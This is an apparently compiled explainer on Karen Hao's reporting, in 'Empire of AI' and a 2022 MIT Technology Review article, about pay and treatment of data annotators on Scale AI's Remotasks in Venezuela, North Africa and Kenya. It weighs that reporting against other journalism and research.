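# Karen Hao's account of Scale AI and Remotasks in "Empire of AI"

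## Scale AI, Remotasks and Hao's 2022 investigation

*Empire of AI* (Penguin Press, May 2025) is a book by the American journalist Karen Hao about OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the industry around it. Hao covered AI for *MIT Technology Review* from 2018 to 2022. She compares AI companies to colonial empires, and her evidence includes the treatment of workers, mostly in poorer countries, who prepare the data used to train AI systems. Scale AI, a San Francisco company that sells such data, hired many of these workers through the website Remotasks. Hao first investigated Remotasks in 2022 with the Venezuela-based reporter Andrea Paola Hernández.

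Hao also reports on two companies that are easy to confuse with Scale. The Venezuelan worker she profiles at greatest length worked for Appen, an Australian competitor. In *Decolonizing the Future* (2025), an interview with Justin Hendrix, Hao described how workers in Kenya for the outsourcing firm Sama read and classified violent and sexual text for OpenAI.

### How people prepare data for AI

Data annotation is the human work of labelling, sorting or rating data so that an AI model can learn from it. A model that has to recognise pedestrians needs many street images in which someone has already marked the pedestrians. During training, software compares the model's guesses with the human labels and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. In *Crowdsourced Production of AI Training Data* (2019), Florian Alexander Schmidt describes two common ways of labelling an image. A worker can draw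 a box around each object, which is fairly quick, or assign every pixel to a category such as road or tree, which can take up to two hours per image.

Lidar annotation is done in three dimensions. A lidar sensor on a car sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a cloud of points in space. The annotator rotates the cloud on screen, finds the points that belong to a cyclist or a parked van, and fits a box around them, often repeating this from one scan to the next as things move.

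Chatbots need another kind of labour, used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people read several answers that a model has given to the same question and mark the better ones. Developers use these judgements to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well on that prediction. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a British worker, John, who questioned AI systems for a Scale AI subsidiary and rated the replies for correctness, conciseness and suitability, at a starting wage of $15 an hour. The news agency AFP (2025) reported that Outlier, the platform on which Scale now recruits more educated workers, has advertised $30 to $50 an hour for people who know biology or can code in Spanish. The work that Hao and Hernández investigated in 2022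 was older and paid much less, and much of it was marking up scans and images for self-driving cars.

Scale hired workers for it through a crowdwork platform, a website that splits work into small tasks and pays a large pool of contractors for each task. The contractors are not employees, so the platform pays nothing when they are idle. Schmidt thinks the main service such platforms sell is the ability to summon thousands of people for a few weeks and then drop them, which works faster when there is a surplus of waiting workers. Companies still need these workers after a model has its training data. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) found that workers on such platforms also check the output of AI systems and sometimes stand in for the AI itself, and they concluded that this labour is a structural part of how companies produce AI.

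### Why carmakers turned to specialised firms

Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, was the standard place to hire people for small tasks for more than a decade. Amazon supplied the marketplace but took no responsibility for accuracy. Clients had to write the instructions, build the tools, choose the workers and check the results. That was good enough for sorting product photos. From 2017, however, carmakers such as Volkswagen and BMW began spending heavily on self-driving cars because they feared falling behind Tesla and Uber. They wanted enormous quantities of labels that were at least 99 per cent accurate, since a mislabelled frame in their data could contribute to a fatal crash.

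Younger firms, including Mighty AI, Hive and Scale, sold finished labels with a guarantee, whereas Amazon had sold access to a crowd of workers. To meet the guarantee, they built their own annotation software, trained and tested workers before giving them better-paid tasks, and put the work through several layers of checks before it reached the client. Most also ran separate websites for clients and workers. Scale used its own name with clients and promoted AI in its marketing to them, but it recruited workers through Remotasks, where it advertised easy money.

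By Schmidt's figures, this left little room for wages. In mid-2018 Scale charged $6.40 for labelling every pixel of an image. If a person without software assistance needed two hours per image, paying them the full price would come to $3.20 an hour and leave nothing for Scale's other expenses. Software shortened the work, but Schmidt still concluded that the platforms could not have made a profit while paying Western minimum wages. He estimated that experienced annotators earned between one and two dollars an hour, and beginners much less. He also found that workers felt better treated on the specialised platforms than on the older ones, because pay arrived every week and staff answered questions. That finding rests largely on five interviews with workers for Mighty AI, most of whom the company had recommended to him.

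Alexandr Wang founded Scale in 2016, when he was a 19-year-old student at MIT, and the company launched Remotasks the following year. For some jobs, Scale first ran the client's data through its own AI to produce rough labels, and workers on Remotasks corrected the mistakes. Other data went to the platform unlabeled. Typically one set of workers made a first pass and another reviewed it. Scale tied each worker's pay to speed and accuracy, so annotators who took more care earned less per hour, while those who rushed risked rejection.

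Scale grew fast, and by 2022 its clients included Toyota Research, Lyft and OpenAI. Investors put in $100 million in 2019. One of them, Mike Volpi of Index Ventures, defended the work to Bloomberg that year by saying that labelling data in an air-conditioned internet café is a better job than pulling a rickshaw. By early 2022 investors valued the company at $7.3 billion, and the US Department of Defense had chosen it as one of several suppliers under an agreement worth up to $249 million.

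### The article and its setting

These details of Scale's growth come from *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), which Hao and Hernández wrote for MIT Technology Review. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit, supported the work and republished it. The article was the second of four parts in Hao's series on "AI colonialism". The magazine had already published a report on Venezuelan annotators by Angela Chen, which also drew on Schmidt and is summarised in Freethink's *In the midst of a crisis, Venezuelans are training self-driving cars*. Hao and Hernández added the workers' own accounts of Remotasks and gave Scale a chance to answer them.

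The series came out in April 2022, although Hao told Hendrix in 2025 that it came out in 2021. Hao's introduction to it, *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order*, is dated 19 April 2022, and Kimberly Adams presented the series as recent that May in *Will the future of AI repeat past injustices?* (2022).

Hao told Kerry Mackereth in *Karen Hao on AI Colonialism and Changing the Stories We Tell* (2022) that she first settled on a narrative arc running from extraction through exploitation and resistance to liberation, and then looked for stories to fit each stage. Venezuela was the story for exploitation. Because Hao chose her cases this way, the article is good evidence of what happened to the people in it but weaker evidence of how common their experience was.

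### Remotasks Plus in Venezuela

Scale first looked for contractors in the Philippines and Kenya, where wages were low and many people spoke good English. (In Schmidt's web traffic data for 2018, the Philippines and India were the largest sources of Remotasks visitors, with 31 per cent each.) Venezuelans made up a growing share of its competitors' workers. The collapse of the oil economy and the hyperinflation that followed had impoverished an educated population with decent internet access just as carmakers needed labels. Schmidt estimates that at least 200,000 Venezuelans were looking for work in 2018 on Mighty AI's Spare5 and Hive's worker site, and they came to make up about three quarters of the workforce on each.

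Scale followed in 2019. According to Hao and Hernández, its executives noticed a rise in sign-ups from Venezuela and saw a chance to turn one of the world's cheapest labour markets into a hub for lidar annotation, its most laborious work. The company recruited with referral codes and a social media campaign that led people to expect good pay. Later that year, Uber bought Mighty AI and restricted access to Spare5, and many Spare5 workers moved to Remotasks.

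Early in 2020, Scale opened a web page for Venezuelans and steered them towards a new invitation-only programme, Remotasks Plus. It presented this as help for people in a historic crisis. Members would get more training, a minimum hourly wage, bonuses and, apparently, a way to advance within the company. The pandemic began within a month, and membership climbed.

Workers began complaining almost at once. They found that the system undercounted their hours, which cut their weekly pay, and that the programme held them to stricter standards than before and was more likely to suspend them for being slow or imprecise. Matt Park, Scale's senior vice president of operations, responded that Remotasks "invests heavily in training and support for all taskers", with Spanish-speaking staff available around the clock and a special boot camp for Plus members. He did not address the missing hours. Workers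 told the reporters that the training and support were not enough to get people to the required standard.

After a few months, Scale capped earnings by not paying workers for any time beyond 60 hours a week. It kept running advertisements with testimonials and stock footage of stacks of dollars. A university student in the programme, who asked for anonymity, told the reporters that the company was lying when it sold the work as a stable long-term job.

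Workers had few ways to object. The trainers and community managers they dealt with were often contractors too, with little power to help and no reason to take risks. Ricardo Huggines, a former computer engineer who joined to support his wife and children, said Scale expelled him after he spoke up about falling pay and rising workloads. Park replied that the company investigates all complaints and may remove people for consistently low performance, fraud or spam, but his published reply did not address Huggines's case.

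The platform crashed, and workers said they were penalised for tasks left unfinished as a result. Scale also had trouble getting money into Venezuela, and at one point switched from PayPal to AirTM, a digital wallet that handled the local currency better. In the programme's Discord chat server, which the magazine gained access to, members often complained that payments were weeks or months late. At the start of 2021 Scale slashed the bonuses. In April it closed Remotasks Plus and returned everyone to the ordinary platform, telling members on Discord that the programme had been an experiment and was now over.

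Many said they never received their final payment. Park said that company records showed "no outstanding payments or pay-related support inquiries from this program". One worker, however, gave the reporters screenshots of an eight-month pay dispute, which a customer service agent marked as resolved even though the worker had not received the money. Her account is compatible with Park's statement, because a ticket no longer counts as outstanding once an agent closes it, whether or not anyone has paid. The records alone therefore don't show whether the workers were paid.

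The Venezuelans who stayed said that conditions on the ordinary platform worsened as well. Some worked for hours on a task and received only a fraction of the listed amount. Others lost unsaved work, and the pay for it, when the electricity failed. Park said the platform saves work automatically.

### Two hours on Remotasks

To check these reports, the magazine opened its own Remotasks account in Venezuela, and Hernández did the work. The technical instructions ran to many pages, and the training material included an animation of a woman showering in dollar bills. Three mistakes seemed to send Hernández back to the instructions, and sometimes the site did not load. A timer ran in the corner of the screen, with no obvious way to pause it for a bathroom break. Park explained that the timer measures inactivity and returns abandoned tasks to the pool for someone else.

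Hernández earned $0.11 in two hours, or 5.5 cents an hour, in which she completed a tutorial and 20 tasks priced at one cent each. Park put the average for workers in Venezuela at a little more than 90 cents an hour, about sixteen times as much. Hernández was a beginner and spent part of her time in training, whereas the average includes people who have practised for months, so her result better reflects a first day on the platform than what regular annotators earned. Even Scale's own average is below the one to two dollars that Schmidt had estimated for experienced annotators in 2018.

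Twenty tasks at a cent each should have brought in $0.20, nine cents more than the reported total, and the reporters do not explain the difference. Deductions for errors, tasks still awaiting review, or a platform fault of the kind workers described could account for it.

### The dispute in North Africa

Remotasks had expanded into North Africa in the two years before the article, and annotators there reported similar problems. Screenshots they gave the magazine indicated that Scale had cut their pay by more than a third within months. Some accounts showed a negative balance, meaning that on paper the worker owed Scale money. Annotators in both regions said that the Filipinos and Europeans they talked to had never been treated this way. Park denied any difference by country, saying, "Payments are determined on a project basis, not a geographical basis." He said that bugs had in rare cases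 caused the platform to display inaccurate pay estimates.

When a group of the North African annotators tried to fight the cuts, the company threatened to ban anyone who engaged in "revolutions and protests". This is better supported than most of the complaints, because there are screenshots from the project's Discord channel as well as testimony from eight workers. The workers also said that Scale introduced a quota and removed people who did not finish enough tasks in a given time, and estimated that about 20 had already lost their places. "They treat us like we're not human," said Hossam Ashraf Esmael, a former community manager at Remotasks who spoke for the eight.

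Park said that in February Scale had adjusted the project's rates to match the average for similar Remotasks projects, and that the company was committed to fair wages wherever it operated. He thus conceded that the rates had changed and disputed only the reason. The article contains no reply from him about the threatened bans.

By then Venezuela's share of Remotasks logins was falling, according to web traffic data, and Scale was buying advertisements aimed at Kenya and holding training camps in Nairobi. (Labellers there told AFP that Remotasks abruptly cut off their access in March 2024.) Calvin Otieno, a Kenyan, had left after four months because he found the pay "very demoralizing". Another Kenyan, whom the reporters call Jana, worked days at a data-labelling firm with a reputation for ethical practice. Because that income no longer supported her child, she also worked on Remotasks from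 three o'clock until morning. Julian Posada, a University of Toronto researcher who studies annotators in Latin America, thought efforts within any one country were unlikely to improve conditions, since a platform can always move to another.

### Oskarina Fuentes and Appen

The article centres on Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, then 32, who labelled data for Appen, not Scale, from an apartment in the mountains south of Medellín, Colombia. She had trained as an oil and gas engineer in Venezuela and joined Appen as a student to earn $10 or $15 a week on the side. By the time she graduated, inflation had made her job offer worthless. She crossed into Colombia in early 2019, fell seriously ill with diabetes and began working for Appen full time because she could do it from home.

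At first she averaged $70 a week, about what a call centre had paid her, and bought a better laptop that qualified her for lidar work. Then more people joined and tasks became scarcer. Some weeks she made $6 to $8, less than the $10 minimum for withdrawals, though occasionally a good task paid $300 in a few hours. Because such a task could vanish within seconds, she installed a browser extension that sounded an alarm and left it on at night. After she missed $100 of work while out on a walk, she walked only at weekends.

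Appen also suspended Fuentes's account, accusing her of "dishonest answers". Its customer service later attributed the accusation to an administrative error. She got the account back after months of messages, which she wrote in English with Google Translate. Appen's spokesperson, Christina Golden, said the company receives thousands of requests a day and answers them in order of priority. Golden also warned that Appen could punish Fuentes if the article named one of its clients, and the magazine removed the name.

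Fuentes was still grateful. "I've survived because of this platform," she told Hao, and she feared that Appen might leave as other companies had. She wanted Appen to become more like an ordinary employer, one that knows its workers fall ill and need health care. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, in *The Venezuelan ghost workers who are feeding artificial intelligence* (2023), put her earnings at $200 or $300 a month, close to the Colombian minimum wage. At 35 she was still on Appen, competing for tasks that paid between 5 and 25 cents, according to *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them*.

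## What the book says about Scale AI, and what it adds

Hao came back to Remotasks in chapter 9 of *Empire of AI*, "Disaster Capitalism". The title is Naomi Klein's term, from *The Shock Doctrine* (2007), for exploiting a natural disaster or an economic crash to privatise services or impose harsher working conditions. In Hao's chapter, companies that sell annotated data benefit from Venezuela's economic crash.

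Much of the chapter retells material from the 2022 article, including Fuentes's years on Appen, the short life of Remotasks Plus and the pay dispute in North Africa. Hao adds that Remotasks later took on the training of chatbots, then shut out the Kenyans who had done some of that work, while Scale turned to specialists at many times the pay. She also makes a larger claim about Scale, which the article described as one of several companies that profited from Venezuela's collapse. In the book, she presents it as the company that made a method of profiting from such collapses.

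The chapter's most painful story is about Mophat Okinyi, who worked in Nairobi for Sama, not Scale. OpenAI had hired Sama to sort text for a filter that would stop its models from producing abusive content. Neon Vagabond's *Empires of AI by Karen Hao thoughts*, a reader's blog, reproduces long passages of this account. Sama made Okinyi a quality analyst on the sexual content team, with a contract to review 15,000 items a month, or around 700 every working day. Some were posts from the internet, and others were texts that OpenAI's researchers had prompted a model to write. Many described child abuse. SuperSummary's study guide to Hao's book gives the pay as $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. Okinyi's mental health broke down, and his partner eventually left him. Sama's contract with OpenAI ended in March 2022. After ChatGPT came out, Okinyi's brother, a writer, lost work to it.

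### From recruitment to departure

According to Hao, Scale picks a country where many people are educated, online and short of money, and attracts workers by paying more than its competitors. In her account, once the competitors have gone, Scale cuts pay, removes workers who complain, and recruits somewhere else.

Daily Maverick's *The new imperialism* (2025) quotes a passage that describes Venezuela as having "the perfect mix of conditions" for this. Lidar work takes a decent computer, a steady internet connection and the patience to learn pages of technical rules. People who have all three can usually find better work, so they will do it for a dollar an hour only in a crisis.

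Mike Hoolboom's *AI* (2025), a set of reader's notes, gives the book's figures for what followed. Within weeks of the programme's launch, earnings began to fall, and workers who had started at $40 a week were soon making less than $6, or nothing. Hoolboom does not name the programme, but the promises he records of new skills, advancement and consistent hours match those of Remotasks Plus. (The $6 to $8 that Fuentes made in bad weeks is a separate figure, from Appen.) At the 90 cents an hour that Scale's Matt Park gave as the Venezuelan average, $40 is about 44 hours of work and $6 is less than seven. A drop that steep probably had more than one cause. Scale may have lowered its rates, but workers may also have found fewer tasks, or lost hours to the faulty time-keeping they described in 2022.

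The claim about competitors fits the earlier reporting less well. According to SuperSummary's account of Hao's chapter, Scale paid more than its rivals at first, then lowered wages once they had moved on and it had a near monopoly. That would make economic sense, since workers with a choice of platforms can leave one that cuts its rates. Spare5 did drop out, but because Uber had bought its parent company, and other rivals stayed. The Pulitzer Center version of the 2022 article describes a divided market in which Scale served prominent start-ups, Appen served Google, YouTube and Facebook, and Hive took clients who were less particular about quality.

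A newcomer in Venezuela still had little choice. Appen sorted accounts into four levels, and the beginners' tasks that led to the better levels had almost disappeared, so people bought established accounts on an underground market and risked losing them. Hive was easy to join, but it paid the least and had workers label the most disturbing material, such as terrorist imagery. Scale could therefore have had a lot of power over pay without driving out any competitors.

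Remotasks' own data help to check the timing. *How do platforms pay data workers?*, by Posada, Quijano and Tubaro, draws on interviews with former members of Remotasks Plus and on the company's records of hours, work quality, bonuses and payments for every Venezuelan in the programme from March 2020 to April 2021. The workforce grew steadily throughout 2020, and many people who had joined for extra money came to depend on the programme as their main income. Participation fell in 2021, partly because conditions had worsened. This looks like a slower decline than the one in Hoolboom's notes. Both accounts could be accurate if pay fell soon after people joined while newcomers kept arriving, or if members stayed because they had no alternative. The records also show that a few contributors did most of the work while the majority put in limited time, so no single weekly figure represents them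 all.

According to Hoolboom's notes, anyone who complained lost access. The evidence published in 2022 was narrower. It consisted of the threats in North Africa, where the removals that workers had counted by then were made under a quota, and Ricardo Huggines's account of his own expulsion. But Huggines had already described much of the pattern that Hao later attributed to Scale. He told the reporters that the company's approach was "to drain each user as much as possible", dispose of them and bring in new ones.

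Scale started in Kenya and the Philippines, both former colonies with a history of call-centre work for American companies. After Venezuela, it returned to Kenya and expanded in other parts of Africa and in Asia. Hoolboom's notes describe the countries it targeted as places with large populations under financial strain who spoke the most commercially valuable languages. They also record that Scale blocked Venezuela from Remotasks altogether after the article appeared.

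Quartz Clippings' *The Dark Side of the AI Revolution Nobody Talks About*, an unsigned summary that adds Nigeria and Pakistan to the list of countries, says Scale itself called all this "the formula". That is a serious claim because it implies a deliberate policy, and the summary is a poor source for it. Its range for Sama's wages is missing the lower number, and at one point the writer claims to have covered the story for the *Wall Street Journal*. Hao does write of a "formula" in a passage that Neon Vagabond copied from the end of the book, but she means OpenAI's mission statement and its usefulness for gathering talent, money and power. In 2022, Hao and Hernández used the word "playbook" for the industry's way of meeting the prices its clients expected.

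Hao also sees price as a main reason that decent employers have not displaced companies like Scale. Several annotation firms have tried to offer the work as a career, but few survived competition with firms that spent less on their workers. Hao expects this to continue until the whole industry has to meet some minimum standard. Mercy Mutemi, a lawyer who represented Okinyi and his colleagues, told her that workers are squeezed twice, once for the middleman's profit and once for the AI company's.

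### Winnie and the chatbot work

The 2022 article mentions OpenAI only in a list of Scale's clients. In the book, Hao explains what kind of labour OpenAI needed. In 2021 the company's leaders decided to turn their language models into products, and they planned to improve the models through more computing power, greater efficiency and better data, partly through RLHF. With InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's safety researchers showed that RLHF made language models much more appealing as products. The company then began using the technique for every task it wanted its models to perform.

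The passages copied by Neon Vagabond describe an odd job. Workers had to write the answers a helpful assistant would give before the model could answer like one. They wrote a marketing email aimed at bargain-hunting dentists, an answer to "Is war good or evil?" that avoided taking a side, love poems, recipes, and summaries of passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. OpenAI supplied pages of instructions on tone and style, and a couple of dozen more on how to rank the model's own attempts. Workers were to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and for most tasks to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. They also had to invent questions, because OpenAI could not foresee everything users might ask.

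OpenAI increasingly found these workers through Scale, according to a long summary of Hao's book on Pedro Doria's wiki. When ChatGPT succeeded after its release in November 2022, other companies wanted the same kind of labour. The demand was well timed for Scale, whose older lines of business had been under pressure.

Winnie, a Kenyan with children to feed, did chatbot work on Remotasks. Each task took her an hour to an hour and a half and paid from less than $1 to $5. These were among the best rates she had seen, and Remotasks had offered her no work for several months before that. She needed $10 to feed her family for a day, which took two or three hours to earn at $5 a task but ten to fifteen hours at $1.

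Hao said in Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* that Winnie never knew when tasks would appear or whom they were for. When they did appear, she worked for up to 22 hours straight to earn as much as she could before they ran out. In 22 hours she could do about 15 to 22 tasks, which would pay less than $22 at the lowest rate and as much as $110 at the highest. (Daily Maverick attributes the 22-hour day to a Venezuelan woman, probably confusing Winnie with Fuentes.) By the time Hao visited in May 2023, the tasks had run out again. Winnie had been waiting for months and was looking for other online jobs, but hadn't found anything reliable. She most wanted the chatbot projects to come back.

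Winnie enjoyed doing the research and reading different kinds of articles for her work, and felt she was constantly learning. Neon Vagabond, who disputes much of what Hao writes about the technology, concluded from this passage that RLHF could be a good job if the terms were fair. Hao similarly told Scientific American that the material Winnie handled was not necessarily traumatic, unlike the text that OpenAI's contractors read for its filter, but that the conditions were "deeply exploitative".

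Winnie did not know who her clients were, so nobody can tell from her story whether she helped train ChatGPT. OpenAI may have been a client, but by early 2023 many companies were using RLHF, and Scale was one of the main suppliers.

### The closure in Kenya

The projects did not come back for long, if at all. In March 2024 Remotasks emailed its Kenyan users that it was "discontinuing operations in your current location effective March 8, 2024". The email said the company had taken them off their current projects and would pay them for completed work through the account on their profile. Wanga (2024) noted in *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* that the company gave no specific reasons.

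*Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* (Musau, 2024) reported that some users received the email in the week of the closure, which gave them a few days' notice at most. On Tuesday 12 March, people who tried to open the site saw a message that they had been blocked. Many of them shared the email online that evening. *Remotasks Website Suddenly Goes Offline Sparking Fears Among Kenyans* (Kenyans.co.ke, 2024) reported that thousands of young people depended on the site.

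For some workers, the trouble had begun months earlier. Okinyi, the former Sama worker, had also worked on Remotasks, and he interviewed others who lost their accounts. *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (Okinyi, 2024) dates the start to December 2023. That month AirTM, the digital wallet these workers were paid through, emailed them that it was investigating money earned on Remotasks, and they found they could not withdraw it. AirTM later emailed them that it was freezing their accounts because of claims that they had obtained the money improperly. The money went back to Remotasks, and on 9 March the platform permanently closed the workers' accounts. Chris, one of the people Okinyi interviewed, could no longer pay his rent and moved in with a friend. Another, Victor, needed the money for a sick child's medical bills.

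The company later told AFP that it had paid for all completed tasks. It acknowledged reducing its presence in Kenya, but said it had closed labellers' accounts because they had broken its rules. A Kenyan workers' group, the Data Labelers Association, was considering legal action over unpaid work.

These statements may conflict less than they seem to. If Remotasks sent the money to AirTM and AirTM later sent it back, the company's records could show a payment for every task even though the worker ended up with nothing. Whether that counts as paying the workers depends on whether they had broken the rules, which neither Okinyi's interviews nor the company's reply to AFP establishes. The company's explanation is also incomplete, because rule-breaking can justify closing an individual's account, but the email ended operations for a whole location, including for people nobody had accused of anything.

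Hao links the closure to quality control and to what the company regarded as scamming. According to the wiki's account of Hao's chapter, some of this was workers using ChatGPT to finish tasks faster. Scale had a commercial reason to object, because a client that orders human answers but receives a chatbot's is training its model on another model's output. Hao criticizes the double standard. Employers in rich countries praise office workers for saving time with the same tool, and the Kenyans had been doing the kind of work that made it useful.

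Scale's needs were also changing. According to Hoolboom's notes, the company's new priority was RLHF by highly educated people, such as doctors, coders and physicists, at about $40 an hour. An hour of that work paid as much as Venezuelans had earned in a week when they started. As chatbots improved, fewer of their mistakes were obvious to an ordinary reader, and it takes a physicist to rank two plausible answers to a hard physics question.

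### North Africa again, and Hao's sources

Quartz Clippings reports that Remotasks eventually removed nearly everyone who had protested in the North African dispute, far more than the 20 or so removals that the annotators had counted in 2022. If so, the company's threat to ban protesters was serious. But the claim comes from the same summary that misstated Sama's wages, and it gives no number or reason for the removals. The quota alone could have pushed out many of the same people.

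Hao used a much wider range of sources for the book than for the 2022 article. Hoolboom counts hundreds of interviews. The reporting is deepest on OpenAI, where she spoke to more than 90 current and former staff, and Deck (2025), in *The True Threat of OpenAI*, calls the result a meticulous history of the company. She also interviewed people from several other AI companies, including Scale. In the article, she and Hernández had based their account of Scale on workers, screenshots, outside researchers and Park's replies.

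The interviews with people from Scale matter most as evidence of the company's motives. Workers can testify that their pay fell and their accounts disappeared, but they cannot know whether managers planned the cuts when they set the higher rates or decided on them later because a client wanted a lower price. SuperSummary, Hoolboom and the wiki all present the sequence of higher rates followed by cuts as Hao's own account and do not trace it to anyone inside Scale.

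## How the account compares with other evidence

Independent work by other journalists and researchers strongly supports Hao's claim that Remotasks paid workers badly and unreliably, and that many of them did not know which company was behind it. The evidence is weaker for her claim that Scale sought out countries in crisis and left when workers wanted more.

### Pay and secrecy

For a 2023 investigation of Remotasks in the Philippines, *Washington Post* reporters interviewed 36 current and former freelancers and, according to Columbia Journalism Review, found that Scale routinely delayed or cancelled payments. Many workers earned less than the Philippine minimum wage, which the trade site Outsource Accelerator gives as $6 to $10 a day, or about $0.75 to $1.25 an hour for an eight-hour day. NextShark's *Multi-billion-dollar SF start-up Scale AI accused of exploiting Filipino workers* repeats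 the case of Charisse, a 23-year-old who made 30 cents in four hours. That is 7.5 cents an hour, close to the 5.5 cents Hernández made in her test a year earlier.

Scale's spokesperson, Anna Franko, replied that the pay system was "continually improving" and that late payments were "exceedingly rare". Thirty-six interviews cannot show how rare they were, since people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter. But notices about late or missing payments were also common on Remotasks' internal messaging platform, which is harder to reconcile with Franko's answer.

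*AI Is a Lot of Work* (2023), Josh Dzieza's article for The Verge and New York Magazine, documents the fall in Kenyan pay that Hao describes. Dzieza spoke to more than two dozen annotators around the world, not all of them on Remotasks. Kenyans told him the platform had averaged about $5 to $10 an hour when it first arrived. By early 2023, the Kenyans he interviewed were making $1 to $3 an hour when there was work. Annotators in the United States generally earned $10 to $25.

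Remotasks could still pay well compared with the alternatives. Joe, a Nairobi graduate, made $1.20 an hour at the outsourcing firm CloudFactory before he moved to Remotasks in 2019 to run training camps at about four times the pay. Ramses, a Venezuelan, told Rest of World in 2021 that he had made "good money" on the platform, though he worked 12 hours a day, seven days a week to earn it. Both stories are consistent with Hao's account, in which good pay also drew people in.

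Dzieza's reporting contradicts what Scale's Matt Park told Hao and Hernández in 2022, that location did not determine pay. A year later Franko told Dzieza that Scale's economists considered the regional cost of living when setting pay, along with the project and the skills it required. Victor, a Kenyan annotator, had already worked this out and was earning double the Kenyan rate by pretending to be in Malaysia. Both statements could be true if Scale gave different countries different projects and priced each one for local workers, but location would still have determined pay.

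Most of the annotators Dzieza spoke with did not know that Remotasks belonged to Scale, including Joe, who had trained hundreds of people for Scale. Neither company's website mentioned the other, which Scale attributed to its clients' demands for confidentiality. The clients were just as hard to identify. Dzieza concluded that Victor had probably helped train ChatGPT, for about $3 an hour, because the instructions for one of his tasks nearly matched OpenAI's. Scale's secrecy also affected workers in the United States. Anna, who rated a chatbot's answers in Texas for $14 an hour, learned more about her client from the chatbot than from Remotasks.

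None of these reporters had figures for the whole workforce. *Forbes* put it at about 240,000 people in 2023, and The Week's *Alexandr Wang* repeated that number. The total does not separate people who worked every day from those who tried the site once, and the company's own Venezuelan records show that a small group did most of the work. The interviews establish that rates fell and payments went missing in several countries, but a typical wage cannot be calculated from them.

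*From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025), a more recent survey, questioned 30 Latin American annotators, and half of those who answered said they received payment only sometimes or infrequently. This adds less than it seems to, partly because the annotators worked for Appen and other companies as well as Scale, so the figure is not specific to Remotasks. Mushro found them through online communities and personal referrals, and is affiliated with Sapien AI, another annotation company. Some of the percentages cannot refer to all 30 people. Mushro reports that 68.8 per cent were women, and in a group of 30 or fewer, only 11 out of 16 gives that result.

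Mushro opens with María, a 34-year-old mother from Caracas who logs on to Remotasks at four in the morning and often finds no work. The paper does not explain whether María answered the survey, gave an interview or is a composite of several women. Her story is also hard to reconcile with Hao's report that Scale blocked Venezuela from Remotasks after the 2022 article, unless the block had ended or María had found a way around it. The story is too uncertain to count as independent confirmation.

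Better evidence of how much Venezuelans depended on this kind of work comes from other platforms. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) draws on 283 questionnaires and 19 interviews with Venezuelans on Microworkers and Clickworker. Platform work was the main income for three quarters of them. People in that position can't easily leave when a platform lowers its rates.

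### Did Scale seek out countries in crisis?

Scale followed its competitors into Venezuela, where people were signing up for Remotasks before Scale began recruiting them. In the Pulitzer Center version of the 2022 article, Schmidt calls the timing of the country's collapse "like a freak coincidence". But he had limited knowledge of Scale, which was not among the six annotation companies whose heads he interviewed for his 2018 study.

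Coincidence can explain why so many Venezuelans were available, but Scale chose how to respond. Its managers knew about the crisis, since they presented Remotasks Plus as help for people living through it. This is good evidence that Scale meant to recruit people in a crisis, though it later extended the programme to other countries, which suggests that managers also saw it as a general way to organise workers. None of this shows that anyone planned from the start to cut workers' pay once they depended on it.

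Data work didn't require a crisis, since Scale had started in the Philippines and Kenya. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) describes Brazil, which had no comparable collapse, as another large hub. The cheapest workers also didn't always get the most work. According to *Where does AI come from?* (2025), one platform limited Venezuelans to 10 per cent of the tasks in its international projects even though they were in the lowest-paid part of the market. Schmidt thought data work depended on a mixture of poverty and good infrastructure, and he expected another country to take Venezuela's place as crises arose elsewhere.

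The pay cuts could have happened without a long-term plan. Former Scale employees told Dzieza that the company's pricing resembled surge pricing, with rates that depended on how many annotators were available and how quickly a client needed the data. A successful recruiting campaign would then push pay down, because more people would be competing for each task. Workers would see the same fall in pay whether or not it was planned, and managers would still be responsible because they chose the system and kept advertising for more workers.

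The evidence gives least support to the idea that Scale left countries because workers asked for more. Someone at the company put the threats against protesters in North Africa in writing, which shows intent, but the threats concerned accounts on one project, not a withdrawal from a country. In Kenya, Joe's students began finding their task queues empty at the end of 2022, and Remotasks then closed its training camps. Joe heard from colleagues that the work was going to Nepal, India and the Philippines. He attributed this to operating costs and did not mention a protest. When Remotasks cut off Kenya in March 2024, it also cut off Nigeria and Pakistan, according to Gold's summary of a Rest of World report. Leaving three countries in the same month seems an unlikely response to demands from workers in any one of them.

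Fraud probably explains some of the account closures. Appen had complained in 2022 about workers who used VPNs, which disguise a computer's location, to get higher rates. Some Venezuelans had heard a rumour that Scale closed Remotasks Plus to punish people who had taken advantage of it. The evidence for Kenya is stronger, because annotators told Dzieza that they rented proxy servers and bought fake identity documents. One ran accounts in several countries and used ChatGPT to finish $10 tasks in minutes. Dzieza lost his own account, along with about $1.50 in earnings, presumably because he had used a VPN. But some of these people started faking their locations or identities only after the work had moved away, so fraud cannot be why it moved.

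Changing demand explains more. Chatbot work, unlike labelling street scenes, needed people who wrote fluent English and understood the culture behind it. Surge AI, a competitor of Scale, rechecked a Google dataset in which workers in India had labelled Reddit posts by emotion, and judged 30 per cent of the labels wrong. The workers had labelled "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance, for example. Surge had an interest in that result because it sells more careful labelling, but clients evidently agreed that such knowledge was worth paying for. In May 2023 Scale began advertising for specialists on its own website, at $45 an hour for law and $25 for poetry. A year later Fortune (2024) described Remotasks' gig workers in Africa and Asia as the people Scale had relied on "until recently".

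Clients' changing needs could explain the lost work in Kenya, but they do not excuse missing wages or only a few days' notice. Dzieza found that AI companies may want thousands of annotators for months, then a dozen specialists, then thousands again. Sonam Jindal of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, told him that workers bear the burden of these swings. Proving the plan Hao describes would require evidence from inside Scale, such as a budget or message showing that managers set high opening rates intending to cut them. Neither Dzieza nor the 2022 article cites such a document.

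### Outlier and Meta

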